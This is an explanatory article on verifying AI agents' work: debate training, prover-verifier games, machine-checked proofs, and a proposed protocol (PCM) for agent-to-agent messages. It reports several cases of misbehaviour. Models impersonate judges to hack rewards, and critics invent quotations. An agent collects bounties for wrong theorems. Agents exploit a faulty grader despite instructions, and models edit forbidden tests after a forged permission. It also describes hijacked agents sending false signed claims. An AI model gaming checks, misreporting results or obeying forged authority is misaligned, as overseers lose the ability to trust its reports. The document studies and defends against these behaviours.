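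Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports gains in mathematics as well, for judges above a certain level of ability. They also found that letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference. The theory of debate depends on many rounds that narrow a dispute, but here nearly all of the gain came from one independent critique.

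### Training against a judge

A model that trains against a judge has many thousands of chances to discover the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

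When the model submitted solutions without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play a critic as well, and rewarded the critic more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

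The steadier accuracy is probably more useful than the extra two points, because outside mathematics developers often have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

But the critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited its critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer rebut the critic offset much of this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such limits will probably teach models to exploit the judge by default. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

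In sum-check, the verifier also limits what the prover may send by rejecting polynomials whose degree is too high. But mathematicians have proved that this limit is enough to stop every prover, whereas Kenton and colleagues found their word limit by trial and error, testing it against the critics their own training produced.

### Training models to write checkable answers

In a prover-verifier game, developers train a model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. They also train a "sneaky" prover to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, so that the verifier becomes harder to fool. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues found that this made the prover's solutions easier for hurried people to check but reduced its accuracy, a loss they called the legibility tax. Their model solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model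 trained only to be correct.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the job between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 school mathematics problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained in roughly the older way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and all their models were small and old.

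They also proved that if training reaches a perfect equilibrium, no wrong solution can fool the verifier. Real training only approaches such an equilibrium. As evidence of progress, they report that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, though it still succeeded.

Self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues described in 2025, keep the older guarantee by not training the verifier. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person specifies the verifier in advance, and it queries the trained model about each answer. The model may fail to prove some correct answers, and researchers can only measure how often that happens. But the limit on the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong answer applies to every prover, however it was trained. The method works only for questions that come with such a verifier, such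 as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

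## AI agents that exchange machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It works for any theorem that mathematicians can state precisely enough, and AI agents now write such proofs well enough to exchange them. In 2026, researchers ran several experiments in which agents with no particular reason to trust one another built on each other's mathematics.

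### What a proof assistant checks

A file for a proof assistant such as Lean or Megalodon contains definitions, theorems and proofs. The program's kernel, which checks the proofs, has a short list of axioms and rules of inference built in. It confirms that every step of each proof follows by one of these rules from the axioms, the definitions or theorems it has already checked.

Suppose an agent wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The file defines a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The agent takes two even numbers, *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, and gives *k* + *m* as the number that, added to itself, equals their sum. The kernel only has to confirm that (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) equals (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), using the rules for addition. In a harder theorem, finding the right number could take a brilliant idea, but checking it would still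 be routine.

The result of the kernel's check is the same whether a proof comes from a famous mathematician, a careless AI agent or a swindler. unsorry, a project that collects Lean proofs from volunteers' AI agents, relies on this and reruns the kernel on every proof that arrives. It had 2,349 checked proofs less than two weeks after it started in June 2026, though the early ones covered facts as simple as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*.

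A kernel uses no randomness, unlike the verifier in an interactive proof. If it works correctly and its axioms don't contradict each other, it will reject a false theorem no matter how many proofs an agent tries. A formal proof also remains convincing when one agent passes it to another, unlike the record of a zero-knowledge proof, because anyone who receives a Lean file can run the kernel on it.

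The receiver still has to watch for shortcuts. An author who is stuck can write "sorry" in place of a Lean proof and finish it later, and any author can add an axiom that assumes the claim being proved. unsorry rejects files that do either. For many proofs it also runs a second, independently written kernel, much as Pollack advised.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, as in Pollack's example of Fermat's last theorem. unsorry's developers call this the one genuine gap in their scheme. To narrow it, they have two agents separately translate each theorem from English into Lean, and people review only the translations that differ. This helps less if the agents are copies of one model, because they can make the same mistake and produce matching translations that nobody reviews.

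### Four agents and a textbook

In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) gave four AI agents about 200 pages of a topology textbook and had them compete to prove its theorems in the Megalodon proof checker. Two of the agents ran on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and two on Anthropic's Claude.

Before the competition, one agent spent about eight hours translating the book's definitions and theorems into Megalodon's language, without proofs. It wrote 230 definitions and 393 theorems, and gave each theorem a bounty in play-money tokens based on how hard its proof looked. The bounties totaled about 45,000 tokens.

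Brown and colleagues then barred agents from changing existing statements, because an agent that could edit a theorem could weaken it until the proof was easy and still collect the bounty. A script compared each new version of the shared file with the previous one, and let agents change proofs but not existing definitions or theorems. Megalodon would mark a theorem as proved only if every result it relied on was also proved or on a list of permitted axioms. Brown and colleagues credit the file's consistency to "proof checking plus statement immutability", not "social trust in the agents".

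The agents built on each other's work. One theorem concerns loops that start and end at the same point of a space. Two loops count as the same if one can gradually change shape into the other, and multiplying two loops means following one and then the other. The theorem is that the loops form a group, a structure in which, among other things, every element has an inverse. Alice proved that following a loop and then retracing it backwards cancels out, and collected 150 tokens. Bob proved the same for the reverse order, and collected 165. Alice proved the main theorem from these and several other results, including 11 small theorems that Bob had proved without a bounty, and collected 100 tokens. Alice did not need to know whether Bob was reliable, because Megalodon had checked Bob's proofs.

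The agents started on the evening of 16 February 2026 with a library of about 19,000 lines and had 121,000 lines 63 hours later, an average of about 39,000 a day. A single agent working on an earlier part of the same book had averaged about 7,000. Most of the difference comes from having four agents, each writing about 10,000 lines a day. The run cost about $150. Brown and colleagues warn that line counts do not measure mathematical value, and they had not asked the agents to be brief.

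Agents could also post bounties of their own, for example on a smaller result that they needed for a larger one. Brown and colleagues traced 709 tokens of these bounties:

| What happened to the bounty | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The agent that posted it proved the result | 279 |
| Another agent proved the result | 114 |
| Nobody had proved the result by the end | 312 |
| An agent removed or rewrote it | 4 |

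Only about one token in six paid for another agent's work, since an agent that collects its own bounty isn't hiring anyone. The agents' market was also tiny compared with the 45,000 tokens the organizers offered. These trades are weak evidence that agents will hire each other, though the table leaves out free help such as Bob's 11 unpaid theorems.

### What the proof checker could not settle

Competition between the agents caused a problem unrelated to logic. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying a tenth of its bounty, but could hold only ten reservations at a time. Bob had used all ten, so it could not reserve another theorem for which it was close to finishing a 3,716-line proof. Alice replaced Bob's unfinished proof with a complete one and collected the bounty, which Brown and colleagues call proof sniping. Alice's proof was valid, so it passed Megalodon's check. Whether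 Alice deserved the whole bounty depends on what the market's rules should be.

Charlie caused a more serious problem when it used the wrong version of Megalodon, entered wrong theorems in the shared file and collected bounties for them. The researchers, who looked over the project several times a day, noticed, reset Charlie's balance by hand and tightened the rules. When Charlie marked those theorems as proved, it was in effect claiming that a check had succeeded. A receiver has evidence of that only if it runs the right checker on the file.

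Freezing the statements also preserved a mistake. The starting file defined cosine and sine as some pair of continuous functions for which cosine is 1 and sine is 0 at zero, their squares always add up to 1, and the usual formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum hold. The real cosine and sine have these properties, but so do two constant functions, with cosine always 1 and sine always 0, since 1² + 0² = 1 and both sum formulas still work. The definition therefore can't be used to prove that sine is ever nonzero.

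The translating agent had checked its definitions repeatedly and people had looked them over, but the mistake in the definition of sine survived. Brown and colleagues suspect that it helped prevent the agents from proving a central result about loops on a circle. The agents wrote a 1,564-line proof of Brouwer's theorem that any continuous map of a disk into itself leaves at least one point where it was. That proof depends on the missing result about loops, so the theorem did not count as proved in Megalodon. The agents were free to add a better definition of sine under a new name, but had not done so by the end of the run.

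### Records on a public scoreboard

The agents in Agent Hunt all worked for one team. EinsteinArena, a website that opened in March 2026, lets anyone's agent join without disclosing who runs it. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents there submit solutions to open mathematical problems, download each other's best attempts and discuss them on a public forum.

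The goal in most of these problems is to find an object that scores as well as possible, rather than a proof. One example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the number is six, because at most six coins fit around a seventh of the same size. The number in eleven dimensions is unknown, but a list of valid positions for 594 balls shows that it is at least 594. A program can check the list by measuring the distance between the balls in each of the 176,121 pairs.

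The site's checking programs are public, so an agent can run them before it submits, and anyone can repeat the result. An agent would therefore gain little here from posing as many agents or returning under a new name. Hints on the forum come with no such check, but an agent that follows a bad one loses only time.

By May 2026, agents had set records on 11 of the 15 problems. Eight of those records improved on the old ones by less than 1%. The improvement was larger for the kissing number in eleven dimensions. That record had stood at 582 for about forty years before people raised it to 592 and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, raised it to 593. Agents on EinsteinArena then raised it to 594, and further work took it to 604.

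Checking only whether an arrangement of balls is valid doesn't show an agent whether it is getting closer, so the site scored invalid arrangements by how much the balls overlapped. Several agents made small improvements to an arrangement with a score of 0.156 before an agent called alpha_omega_agents found a different one that scored 0.0119. An agent called KawaiiCorgi continued that line of solutions and reduced the measured error to about 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that the numbers describing the balls' positions relative to one another were almost whole numbers. When it rounded them, the overlap disappeared.

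That gave 594 balls. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the construction to 604. So open exchange between different people's agents directly produced one of the eleven extra balls and much of the method for finding the other ten. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) notes that a separate multi-agent system, the Station, has since also reported exact arrangements of 604.

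The scoring program also needed repairs. Balls that overlap by 10⁻⁵⁰ still overlap, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits and can round such a small overlap to zero. After launch, Bianchi and colleagues revised the program to use up to 80 digits, and exact arithmetic when a solution consists of whole numbers. They report that they often had to strengthen their checking programs because agents "are optimizing aggressively against the scoring function". One program, for a problem related to the prime number theorem, draws ten million samples, so a top score on that problem is strong evidence but not a proof.

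### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

A flaw in a checker is more dangerous when many agents are looking for flaws and can share what they find. Google DeepMind encountered this problem in a study of how agents collaborate. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published the results in September 2026, according to the technology site tbreak.

Researchers gave 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 conjectures written in Lean. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that these ranged from simple problems to unsolved ones. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that stored every solution the grader accepted. Each problem closed as soon as one agent's solution passed. In the instructions, the researchers forbade cheating and warned that they would detect it and give no credit.

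In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered that the grader would accept proofs of altered statements. Within 27 minutes, agents had used this flaw to get solutions accepted for all 34 remaining problems. Over the whole run, 52% of the solutions the grader accepted were genuine.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents by how they behaved:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
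|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs |

The agents that switched to cheating had seen others get false proofs accepted without punishment. One of them reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Some had also lost problems they were working on honestly to agents that cheated, as in proof sniping but with false proofs instead of valid ones. The rule that closed each problem after one accepted solution put honest agents at a disadvantage, since an agent could spend an hour on a real proof and then find the problem closed.

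Cheating spread through the shared library because agents that went there to study good proofs found false ones and copied the method. The library also exposed the cheating when an agent called prover-beta read the accepted solutions and told its peers, "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" Others posted public warnings, suggested repairs or stopped work in protest. The agents could also send complaints to the organizers, but nobody read them until the run was over. A forum post by skybrian, in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quotes the paper's account of agents that were unaware of the cheating and finished reasoning only to find no problems left to solve.

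### Better checking or better rules

Paglieri and colleagues argue that DeepMind needed more than a better grader, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They expect a contest between patches and new exploits in which the exploiters are faster and more persistent. They compare the shared library to a common pasture or fishery and draw on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage such resources with their own rules and gradually increasing penalties. The whistleblowers had no way to dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalize the agent that submitted it. Clark quotes the paper's description of their efforts as "insufficient without proper institutional scaffolding".

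Agent Hunt suggests that better checking would help more than this implies. Its agents also competed for rewards and could lose them to a faster rival. Brown and colleagues froze the theorem statements because they foresaw that agents might game them, and they report no widespread tampering with the theorems. A grader that reliably tied each proof to the original conjecture would have rejected all 34 false solutions, so the library would have contained none for agents to copy. unsorry has a check for this purpose, and its developers report that it blocked all nine attacks they tried.

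The comparison is not quite fair to DeepMind's agents. The theorems in Agent Hunt came from a textbook, so an honest agent could expect to find proofs. The cheating in DeepMind's run began when the agents reached harder problems, some of which they may have been unable to solve. Agent Hunt also had four agents instead of a hundred, and the first version of its script missed some violations. Nobody knows how well the script would have worked against a larger group trying to get around it.

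Other parts of Agent Hunt support Paglieri and colleagues. Charlie's false theorems passed the checks, and the project recovered because people noticed and had the authority to take back the rewards. DeepMind's whistleblowers noticed too, but nobody with that authority listened to them. If statements are frozen, somebody must also be able to unfreeze a bad one, such as the definition of sine. Even a perfect checker would not have settled the agents' argument over who should get paid for Bob's proof.

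What happened at DeepMind took 27 minutes, so people who check several times a day would have been too slow to stop it. But much of the damage was reversible, because the library kept the accepted solutions and a corrected grader could recheck them and remove the false ones. The honest agents could not get back the time they had spent on problems that closed too early. Institutions have less to do when agents exchange proofs than when they exchange opinions, because a later check can recover the correct verdict on a disputed proof.

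### Proofs from a model nobody else can use

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by a model it had not released. They cover 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

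Many of the manuscripts are hard to judge by reading them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt described some as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. But about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, which anyone can check by running the kernel. The result of that check doesn't depend on how well the manuscript is written or how much OpenAI gains if people believe it.

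If a result has no Lean proof, readers must work through the argument or rely on somebody who has. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

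The number of problems OpenAI tried matters a great deal when judging the unformalised results, though not the Lean proofs. For example, if a model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for one problem in fifty, it would produce 80 wrong results from 4,000 problems. If all 80 were among 372 published results, more than a fifth of the collection would be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

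Readers have even less evidence when a company withholds the proof. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders can judge the claim only by the reputations of OpenAI and the committee.

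A stranger who has a Lean proof must still check that the formal theorem is the one the manuscript announces. This usually takes far less work than reading the proof, but it requires knowledge of the field, and a missing condition is easy to overlook. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts the day after publication, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the changes dealt with problems in statements and hypotheses as well as in proofs. A Lean proof does not support anything a manuscript claims beyond the formal theorem, and it does not show that a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found only seven relevant.

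A manuscript and its Lean file can also contain different arguments. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to what the paper says. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, readers can rely on the Lean file to know that the result is true, but no kernel has checked the paper's argument for why it is true.

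## A refund request from one AI agent to another

Much of what AI agents tell each other concerns events, such as a person approving a refund an hour ago, that a proof checker cannot confirm because they do not follow from axioms. Suppose a customer-service agent, A, asks a payments agent, B, to refund 120 dollars on order 81. A also claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to 200 dollars on this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that A fetched the order from the server api.example.com. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) uses this message to introduce Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol that lets B check such claims.

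### Why a signature is not enough

A and B might communicate through Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for agents to describe themselves and exchange requests. Another widely used protocol, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects a model to tools and data. Both can run over an encrypted channel that shows B who is at the other end, but neither lets B check what that agent says it has done.

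A's signature doesn't help either, because A is the party in doubt. Text planted in a customer's email may have hijacked A, or A may have reported a failed test run as a success. In both cases A would sign the false message with its own key.

### What current models do with a forged permission

B could read the message and decide whether it looks right. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested how current models respond to a claim of permission that nobody gave. The agents had to repair seven pieces of software, each with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. Their instructions prohibited editing the tests. In some runs, the agent received a message signed "principal" saying that a human had given it permission to edit the tests.

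In runs with the forged permission, GPT-5.6 Sol edited the tests in 2 of 18, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 1 of 14, and Claude Fable 5.1 in none of 20. Sol had a full set of programming tools both times, and Gemini undid its edit on the next turn. No model edited the tests in the 150 runs without the forged permission, including some in which the agent heard that another agent had edited them and got away with it. The numbers are too small to rank the models, but the forged permission probably made a difference. If the three edits had fallen at random among all 202 runs, the chance of all three landing in runs with the forged permission would have been less than 2%.

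The agents that resisted had a standing rule they could check the message against. Fable rejected the permission because its source could not override that rule, and Gemini often treated the permission as an attack. B has no rule against refunds. A real approval would arrive as the same kind of text as a forged one, so if B refused every approval it could not verify, it would never pay a refund.

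Zhang also ran teams of three agents, which usually inspected the software before acting on a teammate's diagnosis. B can't do this because everything A describes happened out of B's sight, so B needs a record that A did not write.

### A record that A cannot write

In Ghosh's design, A must submit every tool call to a separate program called the signer, which allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision in a log. The signer holds all the keys, and A cannot read them or write to the log.

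When A wants permission for the refund, the signer asks Alice and records her answer. When A wants the tests run, another program, the executor, can run them and report the result directly to the signer. A may also run the tests itself and report that they passed, in which case the signer records the result but marks it as A's own report. The mark depends on which program delivered the report, so A can't change it by writing "from the executor" on the report.

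A attaches the records that support its claims to its message and asks the signer to sign them together. The signer signs only in the name of the agent that is asking. It adds the time and a number that it uses only once, so that B can refuse a second copy of the same request. B, not the signer, checks whether the claims are true, and can do so without contacting A or the signer.

### Twenty hashes for a million records

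B has to check that the records come from the log, but sending B the whole log would be wasteful. The signer therefore hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, called the root. The signer then signs the root together with the number of records.

Suppose the log has eight records and A wants to show B the sixth. A sends that record and three hashes: the hash of record 5, the joint hash of records 7 and 8, and the joint hash of records 1 to 4. B then does the following:

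1. It hashes record 6 and combines the result with the hash of record 5.
2. It combines that with the hash for records 7 and 8, which gives the hash for the last four records.
3. It combines that with the hash for the first four, which should give the root that the signer signed.

If A had changed a single character of record 6, B would compute a different root. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a thousand records needs 10 hashes and a log of a million needs 20, or 640 bytes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use, made this kind of log common.

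The log is supposed to be append-only, meaning the signer never changes or removes records, but an inclusion proof does not establish this. A dishonest signer could keep two versions of the log and show them to different receivers. Outside witnesses can make this deception detectable by countersigning a root only if it extends every earlier one they have seen. In PCM, B can choose whether to require such witnesses.

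B also doesn't need to see the details of A's unrelated tool calls. The signer stores only a cryptographic commitment to the details of each call, and A opens only the commitments that its claims depend on.

### From a record to a verdict

A can still attach a genuine record to a false claim. It chooses the names of its own tool calls, so it could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a request to read a file, get Alice to approve the request, and show B her approval. PCM guards against this by requiring three linked records: the tool call, the question the signer put to Alice, and her answer. B then compares what she approved with what A is asking for. A could also run the tests with an extra instruction to report success whatever happens, so B accepts only plain commands that begin with one of 42 listed ways to start a test program.

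B gives each claim one of three results:

- *Proven* means that somebody other than A recorded what the claim states.
- *Unproven* means that there is no evidence, or only A's own report, or evidence that B cannot match to the claim with certainty.
- *Failed* means that the evidence is forged or does not support the claim, or that the claim breaks the rules, as with a rigged test command.

B rejects the message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but some are unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat those claims as unverified statements from A. The table shows how small changes to the refund request affect the verdict.

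| What A sends | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 120 dollars, with the records of Alice's approval | accept |
| The same, plus "the tests passed" without evidence | accept-unproven |
| The same, plus "the tests passed" with A's own report | accept-unproven |
| 120 dollars, with one digit of a record's hash changed | reject |
| 500 dollars, with Alice's approval for up to 200 | reject |

B can prove less than A said. Proving the claim about the tests shows only that one particular command finished without an error, which could happen even if A chose tests that check nothing important. A said it had fetched the order, but the matching claim in PCM names only a server. That claim can show that A reached api.example.com, but not that A looked at order 81 or understood it.

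### A permission that can only shrink

When Alice approves, the signer also issues a grant, a signed statement that A may request refunds of up to 200 dollars each on order 81 for the next hour. The signer issues a grant only after a person has approved its exact terms, and that person cannot be the one A runs on behalf of.

If Alice allows it, A can pass the grant on. A might let another agent, C, request up to 150 dollars during the next half hour. C could not then pass on a limit of 180 dollars, even though Alice allowed 200, because the signer compares each new grant with the one before it. A grant that lowers the amount but leaves out the order number also fails. B checks the whole chain again and confirms that 120 dollars is within every limit. Ordinary code makes these comparisons, so A cannot persuade B to pay more.

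The grant limits each request but not the total. If A is hijacked, it could collect 200 dollars several times within the hour by sending a freshly signed message each time, unless B's refund system checks whether it has already paid. Alice also cannot withdraw the grant if she changes her mind, so it stays valid until it expires, after 24 hours at the latest.

### 712 lies

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, including 712 lies in 16 classes. Among these were invented events, tests that had failed, records from another agent's work, expired grants and look-alike web addresses. The tests, downloads and file changes behind the messages really took place, so Ghosh knew which claims were true.

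PCM accepted 10 of the 712 lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as accept-unproven. If B also acted on unproven claims, 86 lies (12%) would get through. A typical check took about a millisecond, and a message with one claim was four to six kilobytes long.

Ghosh also modelled what a receiver could catch with existing protocols.

| Protocol | What the receiver can check | Lies accepted |
|---|---|---|
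| Plain A2A | nothing | 712 |
| A2A with a signed profile | who published the agent's profile | 712 |
| uAgents | the sender's signature and the addressee | 702 |
| Signed web requests (RFC 9421) | the sender's signature, the time, and repeats | 682 |
| SCITT | whether the records are in a known log | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | signed permission for a purchase | 509 |
| AP2 | signed permission for a purchase | 504 |
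| PCM | whether the records support the claim | 10 |

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol from Google, PayPal and others, caught most of the lies about permission. It let through all 450 lies about tests, servers and files because it doesn't cover those. Combining AP2, SCITT and signed web requests still let through 365 lies.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because one author designed the protocol, wrote its software, chose the lies and built the models of its rivals from their specifications. Most of those rivals were not designed to answer the question that the benchmark asks, so their scores mainly show that the question was still open. Ghosh's best estimate for AP2 is 553 rather than 504, since AP2 rejected some lies only because the benchmark did not supply the data it needed.

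PCM's score also benefited from fixes made after the first full run. In that run it accepted 23 of 687 lies, 13 of which exploited gaps that Ghosh had not foreseen. In six cases, B accepted an approval of a different or smaller action, such as a 5-dollar refund when the message asked for 50. In the other seven, the sender wrote an internet address with an extra zero. Two programs read that address differently, so B accepted as proven that the sender had contacted a machine it never reached. Ghosh closed both gaps, added 47 messages and ran the benchmark again. The final score gives little information about gaps that nobody has found yet.

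Ghosh set four targets in advance and reports that PCM missed two. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence, and PCM proved 97.4%. Both honest claims it failed to prove were about reaching a server that answered "not found". The executor recorded that answer as an error, so B rejected the truthful messages.

### Evidence that is out of date

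The 10 lies that PCM still accepts all rely on genuine but outdated records. In five, the tests passed, somebody changed the software and the tests then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. PCM can show that something happened, but not that nothing has changed since, and the sender chooses which records to cite.

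The 1.4% rate (ten in 712) depends on how many out-of-date claims Ghosh put into the benchmark. All ten of those claims succeeded, so a sender that knew about the gap could use it every time. The rate is therefore not a soundness error, which would limit how often any sender could succeed with a false claim.

B can protect itself by refusing old evidence. If it knows that the refund software last changed at noon, it can insist on a test run from after noon. If B has the file, it can hash it and compare the hashes. Ghosh plans a stronger remedy for a later version, in which A would have to include every record from the cited event until it sends the message. The log already chains these records together, so B could detect a missing one.

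### Who runs the signer

PCM also cannot show what A intends, so a hijacked agent can present perfect evidence for any request its grants allow. And PCM cannot show that something did not happen, for example that no manager turned down the same refund earlier.

All of the evidence depends on an honest signer, because B's check shows that the signer signed a record but not that the record is right. In the present version, one key signs messages, grants and roots, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. B must also trust the executor to report honestly what it ran.

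Anyone can check a Lean proof by running the kernel, but relying on a log record requires trusting the company behind the log. If the shop that owns A also runs the signer, B is well protected against a confused or hijacked agent but not at all against a dishonest shop. If B's company ran the signer, the shop would have to report every tool call to a business partner. An outside operator would be a mediator that both sides must trust, which is the problem Danisco and the Danish farmers had. Hardware attestation, a device's signed statement of which program it is running, could at least show B that the signer runs the expected software.

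### Six reasons to rely on an agent

PCM covers only some of the ways B might come to rely on A. Hu and Rong distinguish six, including "claim", which they use to mean only an agent's description of itself.

| Basis | What B would rely on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A's description of its own skills and rules | A may exaggerate or be mistaken |
| Brief | a credential, usually from a third party, such as a safety certificate | the issuer may be careless, or A may have changed |
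| Proof | signatures, logs, zero-knowledge proofs or hardware attestation | A can prove that it correctly did something harmful |
| Stake | a deposit that A loses if it cheats | nobody may notice, or cheating may pay more |
| Reputation | ratings from earlier customers | A may buy ratings, or behave well until a large deal |
| Constraint | limits on what A is able to do | A can do harm within the limits |

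Constraint only limits what a mistake can cost, as Alice's limit of 200 dollars does. Unlike the rest, it gives B no reason to believe A.

Hu and Rong would count PCM's log as proof, but it is much like a brief, since B accepts a statement because a third party signed it. A log record is more specific than a certificate, which might cover A's general reliability. The record shows that Alice approved this refund at this time, so it is harder to use as support for a different claim.

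Existing protocols combine the six in different ways. In November 2025, Hu and Rong described A2A as depending mostly on an "agent card", in which an agent lists its own skills, and on the security controls of the companies that used it. That suits companies that already know each other. AP2 uses a "mandate", a signed credential that records what a customer authorised. This shows that the customer agreed to a purchase, but not that the agent reasoned sensibly before making it.

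ERC-8004, the proposed standard on the Ethereum blockchain, is meant for agents that don't know each other. It sets up three public registries, one for identities, one for customer ratings from 0 to 100, and one for the results of independent checks. In the text that Ethereum publishes, its designers acknowledge that one party can still pose as many customers to inflate a rating, and that the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". The standard makes ratings and checks public but leaves others to work out which raters to believe.

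Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis is enough and that the evidence should increase with the possible harm. For looking up public information, an agent's own description will do. For small, reversible payments, they recommend signed requests, narrow permissions, lasting records and perhaps a small deposit. PCM could give B roughly this much for a 120-dollar refund. For larger risks, they want attestation, formal proofs or several independent checkers, and where lives are at stake, a human as well. They base this advice on a comparison of designs and did not test it.

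### Why a good record is not a good agent

Some of the claims agents make about themselves concern their abilities rather than events. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses of a contract. The hired agent advertises this skill and returns a fluent summary that confuses which party indemnifies which. A log could prove that the agent received the contract and wrote the summary, but not, in advance, that the summary would be right.

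Mittal compares this with the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"). Buyers pay an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw, and both the average price and the quality of the cars on sale fall. Similarly, if every agent can advertise a skill for free and customers cannot tell who has it, a careful agent earns no more than a careless one. Being careful costs money, so no agent is careful. Mittal proves this for a simple model with good and bad agents, in which customers can judge agents only by their advertisements.

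The remedy is a test that costs bad agents more to pass than good ones. Suppose an agent earns an extra 10 dollars if customers think it is good. If passing costs a good agent 2 dollars and a bad agent 15, only good agents will take the test, and customers can rely on the result. If a bad agent could fake a pass for 8 dollars, it would, and customers could no longer use the result to tell good agents from bad.

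Customers can make such a test from tasks whose answers they know. In Mittal's simulation, good agents are right 92% of the time and bad ones 55%. If a customer sets ten of these tasks and requires at least eight correct answers, a good agent passes about 96% of the time and a bad one about 10%. Testing matters more when agents hire other agents, because errors accumulate. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

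Testing every agent is expensive, so customers will want to share results, which means relying on reputation again. They must then also trust whoever tests the agents, which *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) calls the oracle problem. Mittal suggests that testers publish their tasks and full transcripts in an append-only log so that others can repeat the test. This would expose invented results, but not a biased choice of tasks.

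Mittal simulated agents with made-up reliabilities rather than measuring real ones. The simulated market's collapse is also an extreme case, because real customers remember who let them down. But memory helps only if somebody eventually notices the mistakes, and a wrong summary of a contract may go unnoticed until there is a lawsuit.

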